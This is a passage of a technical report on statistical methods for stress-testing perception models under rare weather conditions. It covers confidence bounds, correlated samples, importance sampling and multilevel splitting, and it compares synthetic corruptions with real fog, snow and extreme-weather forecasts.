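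Artefacts build up during a drive because each new frame depends on earlier generated ones. NVIDIA used a standard score to measure the distance between generated and real videos. Even with the best training method, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five. If a car leaves its lane after 18 seconds of generated snow, the tester should repeat the drive in generated clear weather before concluding that the snow caused the error.

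NVIDIA also checked whether OmniDreams ranks driving models correctly. It ran four models through 501 recorded scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs each scene from real camera recordings. Both simulators put the models in the same order by total incidents. This is encouraging, but three of the four were one model with four, two or one cameras, and most people would have guessed their order. The fourth, which did best in both simulators, was built from OmniDreams. The comparison also used a reconstruction instead of real drives. It supports using OmniDreams in place of NuRec on familiar roads, but it did not test OmniDreams's snow and fog, because no new weather was added to the recorded scenes.

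In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) claims that its generator can simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant, even if its cars have never encountered one. The underlying model, Genie 3, learned from a huge and varied set of videos that probably included tornadoes. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data. Ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements, so the simulated lidar data for a tornado is based on much less evidence than the camera images. Waymo presents examples but no figures on how closely they match real sensor data.

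Generated weather is also hard to match to the fog specification because a prompt such as "thick fog" doesn't set a visibility in metres. The tester can estimate visibility from objects at known distances. If the contrast between the letters and background of a road sign 40 metres away falls to 22% of its original value, the visibility is about 80 metres. A sign 20 metres away should then keep about 47% of its contrast. If it keeps 80%, contrast in the image doesn't fall with distance as it does in real fog, so the image can't be assigned to any row of the specification.

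## Estimating failure rates when examples are few

Sorting the 200 fog images by visibility leaves few in each row of the specification. Suppose 30 of them show a visibility of about 50 metres, and the detector misses one of the 30 pedestrians. The observed miss rate is 3.3%, below the 5% limit. But a detector with a true miss rate of nearly 15% would do this well about one time in twenty. The specification requires the upper end of the margin of error to be below the limit, so the detector hasn't passed.

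### Bounds for small segments

The figure of nearly 15% is an upper 95% bound, the highest true miss rate at which a result this good would still occur 5% of the time. It is easiest to calculate when the detector misses nobody. If the true miss rate is *p* and the images are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* images is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

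When a test produces no failures, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of examples tested. With no misses in 200 fog images, the bound is 1.5%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 images without a miss.

Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group or sex. There *n* is the size of the subgroup, so 49,800 good results in clear air don't tighten the bound for fog. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more flexible formula. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound for 200 images rises to 2.3%.

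A detector can also pass with a few misses if the test is larger. The table shows how many independent images are needed to keep the upper 95% bound within a given limit.

| Limit | No misses | One miss | Four misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 181 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 913 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 9,150 |

To meet the 5% limit in a test of 200 images, the detector can miss at most four pedestrians, or 2%. Even good detectors often fail a test this small. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% would pass only about 28% of the time with 200 images, but about 80% of the time with 650.

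The most common margin of error, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, is unsuitable for small segments. If there are no misses, the standard error is zero, and so is the margin. With a true miss rate of 2%, this would happen in about 13% of tests on 100 images. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known success rates. With 100 examples, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so in only 92.5% of cases.

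Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still works when the failure rate is near zero. For 40 misses in 200 images, the Wilson interval runs from 15% to 26%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method used for the table too cautious, but for a safety limit, overstating the uncertainty is better than understating it.

The strength of the evidence from a test without failures depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to get harmful answers from language models. The method compares how likely a result is under two possible failure rates. Suppose the miss rate in fog is either 5% or 2.5%. Finding no misses in 200 images is strong evidence for the lower rate, because that result is about 180 times as likely under it. If the two possible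 rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.1 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is very weak evidence. One miss in the 200 images would be stronger evidence, because it is 1.8 times as likely under the higher rate. By Kaur's formula, no misses and one miss are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about 0.35% and the lower rate is half that.

### Correlated frames and perturbed copies

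These bounds assume that every image is a separate piece of evidence. Frames from one drive share the same fog, camera and streets, so the detector tends to succeed or fail on many of them together. If *n* frames come from drives with *m* frames each, then

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

The within-drive correlation *ρ* is 0 if misses in different frames of a drive are unrelated, and 1 if the detector misses either every pedestrian or none in each drive. The table uses *ρ* = 0.5.

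| Frames | Drives | Frames per drive | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 80 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 20 |

If the 200 fog frames come from ten drives, they provide about as much information as 19 independent frames. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 15% instead of 1.5%. With 40 misses, the interval runs from 8% to 42%. Extracting ten times as many frames from the same recordings hardly helps, so the tester should record more drives.

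The tester can estimate the standard error without knowing *ρ*. Suppose the ten drives have 16, 14, 6, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 misses in 20 frames each. Treating each drive's miss rate as one observation gives an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 30.5 percentage points. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 points if the frames were independent. The tester can also draw ten drives at random with replacement, calculate their overall miss rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups this way.

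Ten drives is still a very small sample. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the usual intervals were unreliable for small grouped samples, even after a correction for grouping. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each drive has its own miss rate and these rates vary around a common average.

Perturbed copies of an image are often even more alike than frames from the same drive. A hundred foggy versions of one photograph all show the same person in the same coat in front of the same wall. The detector may miss the person in every version if the coat matches the wall, or find them in every version if the coat is bright. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that when the results in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. Even if the hundred results vary, they measure how often the detector misses this pedestrian, not pedestrians in general.

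Suppose a tester can make 1,000 runs of a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians, and the results on copies of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.8. Testing 100 copies of each of ten photographs gives a standard error of 11.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for one copy of each of 1,000 photographs. Several copies of each photograph are still useful when the script has random parts, but they can't replace more photographs.

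Using the same photographs does help when the tester wants to measure a change. In the earlier severity sweep, fog with 80 metres of visibility made the detector miss 24 pedestrians it had found in clear air and find four it had missed. The miss rate rose by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.53. With separate sets of 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy photographs, the standard error would be 0.76 points. To match the paired test's precision, the tester would need about twice as many photographs in each set.

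### Many segments, some false alarms

A tester who divides the data by weather, road type and time of day can easily end up with 40 segments. Suppose the detector is equally good in all of them, and the tester flags a segment if its miss rate is so high that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. If the segments are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^40 = 0.87.

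On average, the tester will flag two segments that have nothing wrong with them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the tester flags a segment only if its p-value is 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the segments overlap, but it also makes real problems harder to detect.

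Two other, less strict corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 / 40, the next with 0.05 / 39 and so on, flagging segments until it reaches a p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never flags fewer segments. The Benjamini-Hochberg method aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the flagged segments. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *k* / 40, then flags the first *k* segments. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0012, 0.0015, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, Holm's method flags two segments and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four.

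Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for weaknesses because someone will check the flagged segments anyway. Holm is better if each flagged segment leads to an expensive repair. *evalci* offers both and applies them to every comparison made, including those the tester might prefer not to report.

Upper bounds need a similar correction if the tester wants all 40 to hold at once. With 200 images per segment and no misses in any, each bound rises from 1.5% to 3.3%.

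A rule that requires a pass in every condition needs no correction. If a detector must pass at all five visibilities and its true miss rate is too high at 50 metres, it has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But good detectors also fail more often under this rule. A detector with a 90% chance of passing at each visibility has only a 59% chance of passing at all five if the results are independent.

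### Why the worst segment improves on fresh data

Suppose the 40 segments have 100 images each and the detector's true miss rate is 5% in every one. By chance alone, some segments will have two or three misses and others eight or nine. The worst will have about ten on average, which makes its miss rate look twice as high as it is. On 100 new images of that condition, the unchanged detector will miss about five pedestrians. A team that retrained the detector in the meantime could easily mistake this drop for an improvement.

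The effect also occurs when the segments' true failure rates differ. The segment with the highest observed rate usually ranks first partly because its true rate is high and partly because of bad luck, which doesn't carry over to new images. The effect is strongest when segments are small and numerous, as they usually are after slice discovery.

The held-out check described earlier removes this bias and reduces the correction for multiple tests. If the tester picks the three worst of 40 segments and checks only those, the threshold for each is 0.05 / 3, or 0.017, instead of 0.00125.

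When there are too few images to hold any back, the tester can pool information from related segments. This moves each segment's observed rate towards the average of its group:

pooled rate = group average + *w* × (observed rate − group average),

*w* = *B* / (*B* + *a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*).

Here *a* is the group average, *n* is the number of images in the segment, and *B* is the variance of the true miss rates between segments. Suppose the segments are road types in fog, with an average miss rate of 8% and true rates that typically differ from it by 3 percentage points, so *B* is 0.0009. If a segment has 10 misses in 50 images, the observed rate is 20%, *w* is 0.38 and the pooled rate is 12.6%. With 100 misses in 500 images, *w* would be 0.86 and the pooled rate 18.3%.

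Pooling improves the estimates on average but can hide a segment whose failure rate really is unusual. If the 50 images are the only ones that show children, their 20% failure rate may be real, and moving it towards the rate for adults would be a mistake. Testers should pool only segments they have good reason to think are similar, and should report the observed rate as well.

### Importance sampling

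Very rare failures remain hard to measure with any of these methods. To estimate a failure probability *p* with a standard error of 10% of *p*, a tester needs about 100 / *p* random trials, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. But if a script or simulator can produce the conditions, the tester can choose which ones to run.

Importance sampling runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in use, and *Q*(*x*) the probability with which the tester selects it. Then

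estimated failure probability = (1 / *n*) × sum over runs *i* of *F*ᵢ × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *Q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *F*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the detector fails when it misses a pedestrian in every frame as the car approaches. Very dense fog occurs in one encounter in 10,000, but the tester uses it in half of 2,000 simulated encounters. Each failure in fog has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the detector fails in 100 of the 1,000 foggy encounters and in none of the others, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Random sampling would need ten million simulated encounters for the same precision.

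But this small error applies only to failures in fog. The other 1,000 runs had no failures, so by the rule of three the failure rate outside fog could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling works only if the tester already knows where nearly all the failures occur. If the detector also fails in low sun and the tester rarely selects it, the estimate may be far too low even though its margin of error is small.

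The method also becomes unreliable when many variables change at once. With independent noise on 100 pixels, the weight is a product of 100 ratios. If each ratio can be 1.5 or 1/1.5, the largest weight is 1.5^100 (about 4 × 10^17), so a few runs can determine the whole result.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which dates from research on particles in 1951, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It requires a score that shows how close the model is to failing. For the pedestrian detector, this could be its confidence that a pedestrian is present, with anything below 0.50 counting as a miss. The method works as follows:

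1. Draw 10,000 sets of fog conditions from the assumed distribution, create the images and run the detector.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest confidence. The highest confidence among them becomes the new threshold.
3. Copy these 1,000 until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, many times over. Reject any change that takes the confidence above the threshold, and reject some changes towards unlikely conditions, so that the copies keep to the assumed distribution.
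5. Return to step 2 and continue until the threshold reaches 0.50.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that passed each stage. In this invented example, the share is one in ten at each stage, so six stages give a probability of one in a million.

| Stage | Confidence below | Share of the previous stage | Share of all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
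| 2 | 0.87 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the 10,000 cases in each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 7% of the estimate. It is larger in practice because many cases are copies of the same few survivors. Step 4 makes the copies less similar, but every change requires another run of the model. Webb and colleagues made 1,000 changes to each copy at each stage. With that many changes, estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate takes at least 50 million runs, about half as many as random sampling. The reduction is much larger for a one-in-a-billion failure rate, which takes roughly 80 million runs instead of 100 billion. They found that 100 changes gave similar results on a small network, which would cut the number of runs to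 a tenth.

That network predicts whether two cars will collide. It is small enough that other researchers could prove which of 500 stated requirements it can violate, and they found 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, while random sampling missed the eight rarest even with ten billion samples. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with random sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328 requirements. Splitting would never end if a failure were impossible, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. They also used splitting on image classifiers, where its estimates agreed with those from random sampling whenever failures were common enough to compare the two.

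For the image classifiers, each estimate covers only failures caused by adding random noise to a single photograph. An estimate of one in a million for that photograph is still only one observation about photographs in general, just as a hundred perturbed copies of it would be. To estimate the miss rate for pedestrians, the tester has to repeat the process on many photographs or vary the pedestrian and street as well as the noise.

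Splitting also needs a score to guide it towards failures. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates one from embeddings of known failures and successes. The closer a new input's embedding is to the failures, the higher its score. On perturbed pictures of handwritten digits, standard splitting overestimated the average failure rate by a factor of 2.4. With the new scores, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller.

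The average failure rate in that experiment was about 0.4%, which random sampling can measure without difficulty. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurate the method is for one-in-a-million failures. The mathematical guarantee in *SCARCE* limits how far the estimate can exceed the true value (to a factor of 20 at 95% confidence), but it doesn't protect against underestimates, which are more dangerous. A score based on known failures also may not guide the method to a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

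In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a splitting method to find extreme heat waves in a climate model. They first scored each of 400 simulations by its current temperature, which was a poor score. They found no heat wave rarer than about one in 100 years, as though the climate had an upper limit. When they instead used an AI weather forecast to predict which simulations were heading for a heat wave, the same number of simulations gave accurate results for events as rare as one in 50,000 years. They could check this only because their climate model needed little enough computation to simulate 50,000 summers directly.

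Such heat waves could be useful inputs for testing an electricity forecaster, but Lancelin and colleagues caution that their study doesn't address how well the climate model's extremes match real ones.

### The assumed distribution of conditions

Every estimate of an overall failure rate depends on assumptions about how often each condition occurs. The next table combines the miss rates from the earlier severity sweep with two invented distributions of fog.

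| Visibility | Miss rate | Share of fog on the coast | Share of fog in the mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2.2% | 50% | 30% |
| 120 m | 2.7% | 25% | 25% |
| 80 m | 4.0% | 15% | 20% |
| 50 m | 12.0% | 8% | 15% |
| 30 m | 43.0% | 2% | 10% |
| Overall miss rate | | 4.2% | 8.2% |

The same detector meets a 5% limit on the coast but exceeds it in the mountains. The choice of weather distribution matters more than the margin of error from testing 1,000 photographs, which is a little over one percentage point. Testing more photographs would narrow that margin, but choosing the right distribution requires weather records from the places where the cars will drive.

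The assumption is harder to check for random noise, because nobody keeps records of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested image classifiers with noise that could change each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. When all changes within that limit were equally likely, ResNet-18, a fairly small network, still recognised 95% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures it had recognised without noise. The share fell to 53% when a program searched for an unfavourable distribution within the same limit, and to zero when the search was for the single worst change to each picture.

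The 53% is meant as a cautious estimate for a tester who doesn't know the real distribution, but it is not a guaranteed minimum. In theory, noise tailored to each picture can do at least as much harm as noise that ignores the picture. Yet in a comparison on CIFAR-10, another image collection, the share was 84% with tailored noise and 73% with noise that ignored the picture, so the program must have missed worse distributions in the tailored case. The 53% may also be too pessimistic, since real sensor noise isn't chosen to be the pattern most likely to fool a classifier.

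### Worst-case search

A worst-case search looks for conditions that make the model fail, regardless of how often they occur. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial rain in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack*. Their program adjusts physical properties such as the rain's density and direction and the lighting, and keeps the settings that most impair CLIP's performance. On 300 photographs of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 97% to 35% for one version of CLIP and from 98% to 58% for the most robust of the four versions.

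The first model misclassified 65% of the photographs under the rain that the program had chosen, but this doesn't mean it would misclassify 65% of photographs taken in rain. For one photograph, half of all rain patterns might cause an error, and for another only one in 10,000. The search counts both as failures. It also limits how much the rain may alter the picture, but a slightly altered picture can still show rain that never occurs in nature.

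A worst-case search is the right test when someone might deliberately choose conditions that make the model fail. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are. Nobody chooses the rain, so for rain the search mainly helps discover weaknesses. A single failure under plausible rain disproves the claim that the model always works in rain, and the image may show why it failed.

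The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how well the search separates safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. A search that succeeds equally often against both kinds provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

After a search finds failures, the tester can use random sampling to estimate how often they occur. Suppose all the failures found for the pedestrian detector involve heavy rain at dusk. The tester draws 1,000 sets of such conditions from weather records, adds the rain to 1,000 different street images, and finds that the detector misses 30 pedestrians. If one encounter in 500 takes place in heavy rain at dusk, about six in every 100,000 encounters overall end in a miss under these conditions. This estimate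 holds only if the detector would miss the same share of pedestrians in real rain.

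## Comparing stress-test results with failures in real conditions

A detector that misses 3% of pedestrians in artificial rain may miss 3% in real rain, or 10%. Measuring how well artificial tests predict real failures requires running the same models under both conditions. The medical study of counterfactual images did this for hospital scanners, and researchers have since done it for driving scenes in bad weather. The driving comparison does not cover extreme conditions, because few people have photographed them. Weather forecasting provides part of the missing evidence, since AI models already produce forecasts every day that can be checked against each new storm or heat wave.

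### Scripted and real bad weather on the road

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. All the models learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in typical weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. The researchers ran each model on two sets of images. The first was Cityscapes images altered by the 15 scripts of ImageNet-C, all at severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The second was ACDC, a collection of real photographs taken in similar places in fog, rain and snow and at night.

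The score was the mean intersection over union (IoU) across classes. A class's IoU is the number of pixels that both the model and the human labellers assigned to that class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. If the labellers marked 1,000 pixels as "person", the model marked 900, and 800 of these overlap, the IoU for that class is 800 / 1,100, or 73%.

The table shows how closely the models' scores on scripted images tracked their scores on real ones. The last column adds a 95% range for each correlation, calculated assuming 26 independent models, the number of designs that Agnihotri and colleagues list for Cityscapes.

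| Scripted condition | Real condition | Correlation across models | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Many of the models share components, so the true ranges are probably wider. Even so, performance in scripted snow clearly predicts which models do well in real snow, while the results for fog and night are compatible with no relationship. The brightness script makes images lighter, so it was unlikely to be a good substitute for night. The fog script does not account for distance, which may be why it predicts poorly. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison with scripts that do.

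Scripted frost predicted performance in real fog better than scripted fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that laying a semi-transparent picture of frost over an image may affect a model much as real fog does. The ranges for the two scripts overlap so much that the difference could also be due to chance. In either case, a tester can't assume that a script predicts a real condition just because the two share a name.

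Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that synthetic corruptions are a "reliable proxy" for real ones and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. They limit this claim to comparisons between models and acknowledge that it doesn't hold for every corruption. The limited claim is reasonable for choosing between models when no real images are available. But the advice to stop collecting real images goes too far, since synthetic fog was a poor proxy for real fog in their own results.

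The correlation of 0.759 may also say little about weather because, as with the mean corruption error, accuracy on clear images can account for much of a model's score. Let *a* be the correlation between scripted and real scores, *b* that between clear and scripted scores, and *c* that between clear and real scores. The correlation that remains among models with equal scores on clear images is

remaining correlation = (*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²)).

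If *b* and *c* were both 0.8, the remaining correlation would be only 0.33, and most of the scripted test's success would come from information that an ordinary test already provides. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report *b* and *c*, so how much the scripts add is unknown.

The result also does not automatically apply to pedestrian detection. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, tests 61 object detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions. It again makes the comparison with real weather only for segmentation.

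### From a ranking to a failure rate

A correlation across models can help a team choose a detector, but it doesn't tell the team how often that detector will fail. Here are three invented detectors:

| Detector | Missed in scripted fog | Missed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 9% |
| B | 4% | 12% |
| C | 6% | 18% |

The scripted and real miss rates have a correlation of 1, but each scripted rate is a third of the real one. With a miss-rate limit of 5%, models A and B pass the scripted test, but all three models fail in real fog.

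The tester therefore needs some real images to calibrate the script. Suppose the tester has 300 independent images of real fog with 80 metres of visibility, and detector A misses 27 of the 300 pedestrians. The miss rate is 9%, with a 95% interval from 6.3% to 12.8%, so the real rate is between about two and four times the scripted one. The tester could multiply the scripted miss rate at 50 metres by the same factor, but this assumes that the script is equally wrong in thicker fog. The tester can't check that assumption with ACDC, because its images show ordinary bad weather instead of extremes.

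### Embedding distance as a realism check

A tester who has real fog images but no labels for them can still check whether scripted fog resembles real fog. Good scripted fog should lie close to real fog in the embedding space. The check works as follows:

1. Collect real fog images and clear images from the same cars and roads.
2. Apply the fog script to the clear images, at the visibility of the real fog.
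3. For each scripted image, find the distance to the closest real fog image. A simple measure of distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
4. Measure the same distance for the unaltered clear images, and for real fog images from drives that are not in the comparison set.

The last step compares the distance for scripted fog with the distances for clear images and real fog. Suppose the average distance is 0.30 for clear images, 0.16 for scripted fog and 0.12 for real fog from other drives. The scripted fog then closes (0.30 − 0.16) / (0.30 − 0.12), or 78%, of the gap between clear images and real fog.

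Closest distances don't show whether the scripted images cover the full variety of real fog. The Fréchet distance, a common measure for comparing whole sets of images, takes both the average and the spread into account. If each embedding were a single number, it would be

distance = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages of the two sets and *s*₁ and *s*₂ their standard deviations. Suppose both sets have an average of 5, but the standard deviation is 2 for real fog and 0.5 for scripted fog. The distance is then 2.25, and all of it comes from the script making every image too much alike.

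A very small distance can also be a bad sign, because a generator can score well by copying real examples. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, checked for this in StormGen, a generator that extends the first hours of a real storm into a full sequence of hourly rainfall maps. They measured how far each generated storm lay from its nearest training example and how closely it resembled a separate set of real storms. On both measures, the generated storms were similar to real storms the generator had not seen. An older method, which moves recorded storms to new locations, produced either near-copies or storms that no longer resembled real ones. Tsao and colleagues note that these distances measure duplication and resemblance, not how likely a storm is to be physically realistic.

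For driving images, the check can mislead. Embeddings carry traces of the camera, so scripted fog may lie far from real fog only because a different car recorded the original images. The embedder may also respond to different features from the detector. For example, it could be insensitive to fine noise that hides a pedestrian, or very sensitive to a colour cast that doesn't affect detection. Even a script that looks unrealistic can be useful. Agnihotri and colleagues found that scripted snow predicted real performance well, although it looks different from real snow to a person. Using the detector's own internal numbers as the embedding reduces the mismatch, but then the tester has to repeat the check for every detector.

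In extreme conditions, the distance between scripted and real images in the embedding space becomes ambiguous. If the thickest real fog in the collection has a visibility of 80 metres, a correct image of 30-metre fog should lie some way from all of it. A short distance might mean that the script hasn't made the fog thick enough. The tester can instead check whether scripted fog follows the same path through the embedding space as real fog does at 200, 120 and 80 metres. If it does, the script is more credible at 50 metres and, to a lesser degree, at 30. Where labels exist, checking the detector's miss rates against real images is still better evidence.

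### How weather forecasts make extremes testable

A conventional weather forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather to predict the state several hours ahead, and it repeats the prediction step to forecast further ahead. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

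Extreme conditions are easy to identify for a forecasting model because researchers know when its training data ended and the highest value it contained for each location. They can pick out later events that exceeded those values and compare the forecasts with what happened, but no comparable record exists for fog on roads.

### Withholding the strongest storms from training

Researchers can also create an extreme condition by removing the strongest events from the training data. Because these events really happened, researchers know the correct answers and don't have to script anything. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment, which some of them published in 2025. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

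A 2025 study trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet. One version was trained without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, and it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms. Other versions' training data lacked these cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the Atlantic or the Pacific. These versions had skill in forecasting category 5 storms everywhere, including in the basin where their training data had none.

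Sun and colleagues call learning from weaker events in the same place "extrapolation", and learning from equally strong events elsewhere "translocation". The experiment supports translocation and counts against extrapolation, at least for that model. The design is good because the versions differ only in their training data. Its main limitation is that it tests a training procedure rather than the exact model a forecasting centre would use.

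StormGen gave a more encouraging result. Tsao and colleagues trained it without the 96 storm sequences that exceeded a chosen limit of duration and peak intensity, including those from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then had it generate 32 versions of each missing storm from its initial rainfall. For a typical storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen generated 64 versions lasting between 32 and 96 hours, compared with the 71 hours covered by the available record.

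This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because the researchers instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the starting weather. A range of 32 to 96 hours is also too wide to be very useful for forecasting Harvey, though it may be useful to an engineer who needs many possible storms.

The developer of the pedestrian detector could run a similar test. Suppose the training images include fog with visibility down to 80 metres. The developer removes the images with visibility below 120 metres, retrains the detector with several random seeds, and tests it on the real 80-metre images. If the miss rate rises from 4% to 15%, detectors trained this way perform badly in fog slightly thicker than any in their training images. The original detector may then have similar trouble at 50 metres, but the test doesn't give its miss rate there, because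 the step from 80 to 50 metres removes more light than the step from 120 to 80.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai far more rain than any storm there in the training data. Sun and colleagues report that the ERA5 average for an area of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres between 1979 and 2020. They estimate that a day this wet occurs about once in 150 years.

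| Forecast | Peak 12-hour rainfall |
|---|---|
| ERA5 (what happened) | 60 mm |
| GraphCast and AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

For Dubai's record storm, GraphCast and AIFS forecast rainfall well above the city's previous maximum. However, the storm was a type of low-pressure system that is common further north, and the training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more.

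To test whether those other storms had helped, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres in 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The new version still predicted the winds and pressure of the 2024 storm correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed over 72 other forecasts. But its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. This suggests that the original forecast relied on storms elsewhere and not only on Dubai's own weaker storms, since only the data from elsewhere had changed.

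This is strong evidence that what GraphCast learns in one region affects its forecasts in another, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the strong storms were missing from the training data. This is because the altered data contained false examples, in which very moist storms produced little rain, and these may have taught the model to limit rainfall in all such storms. Removing the storms and training from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would avoid this problem, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

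The researchers' analysis of the Dubai storm inspired the cyclone experiment, so although both results support the explanation that a model can learn from other regions, neither predicted the other. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (November 2026) also cautiously concludes that this kind of learning may succeed when other regions have had closely similar events.

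AI weather models can underpredict extreme rainfall even when their training data include stronger storms. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainfall events of the same type between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 millimetres, yet its five-day forecasts for these events peaked between 30 and 60 millimetres. This is partly because AI weather models tend to smooth out small features, which flattens narrow bands of intense rain. FuXi had the same problem in Dubai, where it could predict 44 millimetres one day ahead but not five days ahead. Training on more extreme storms might not correct errors caused by smoothing.

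### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

A single storm can't show how a model performs in general. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind speed over land went beyond its range in the training period. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to define the records separately for each calendar month and each grid cell, which is about 28 kilometres across at the equator. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

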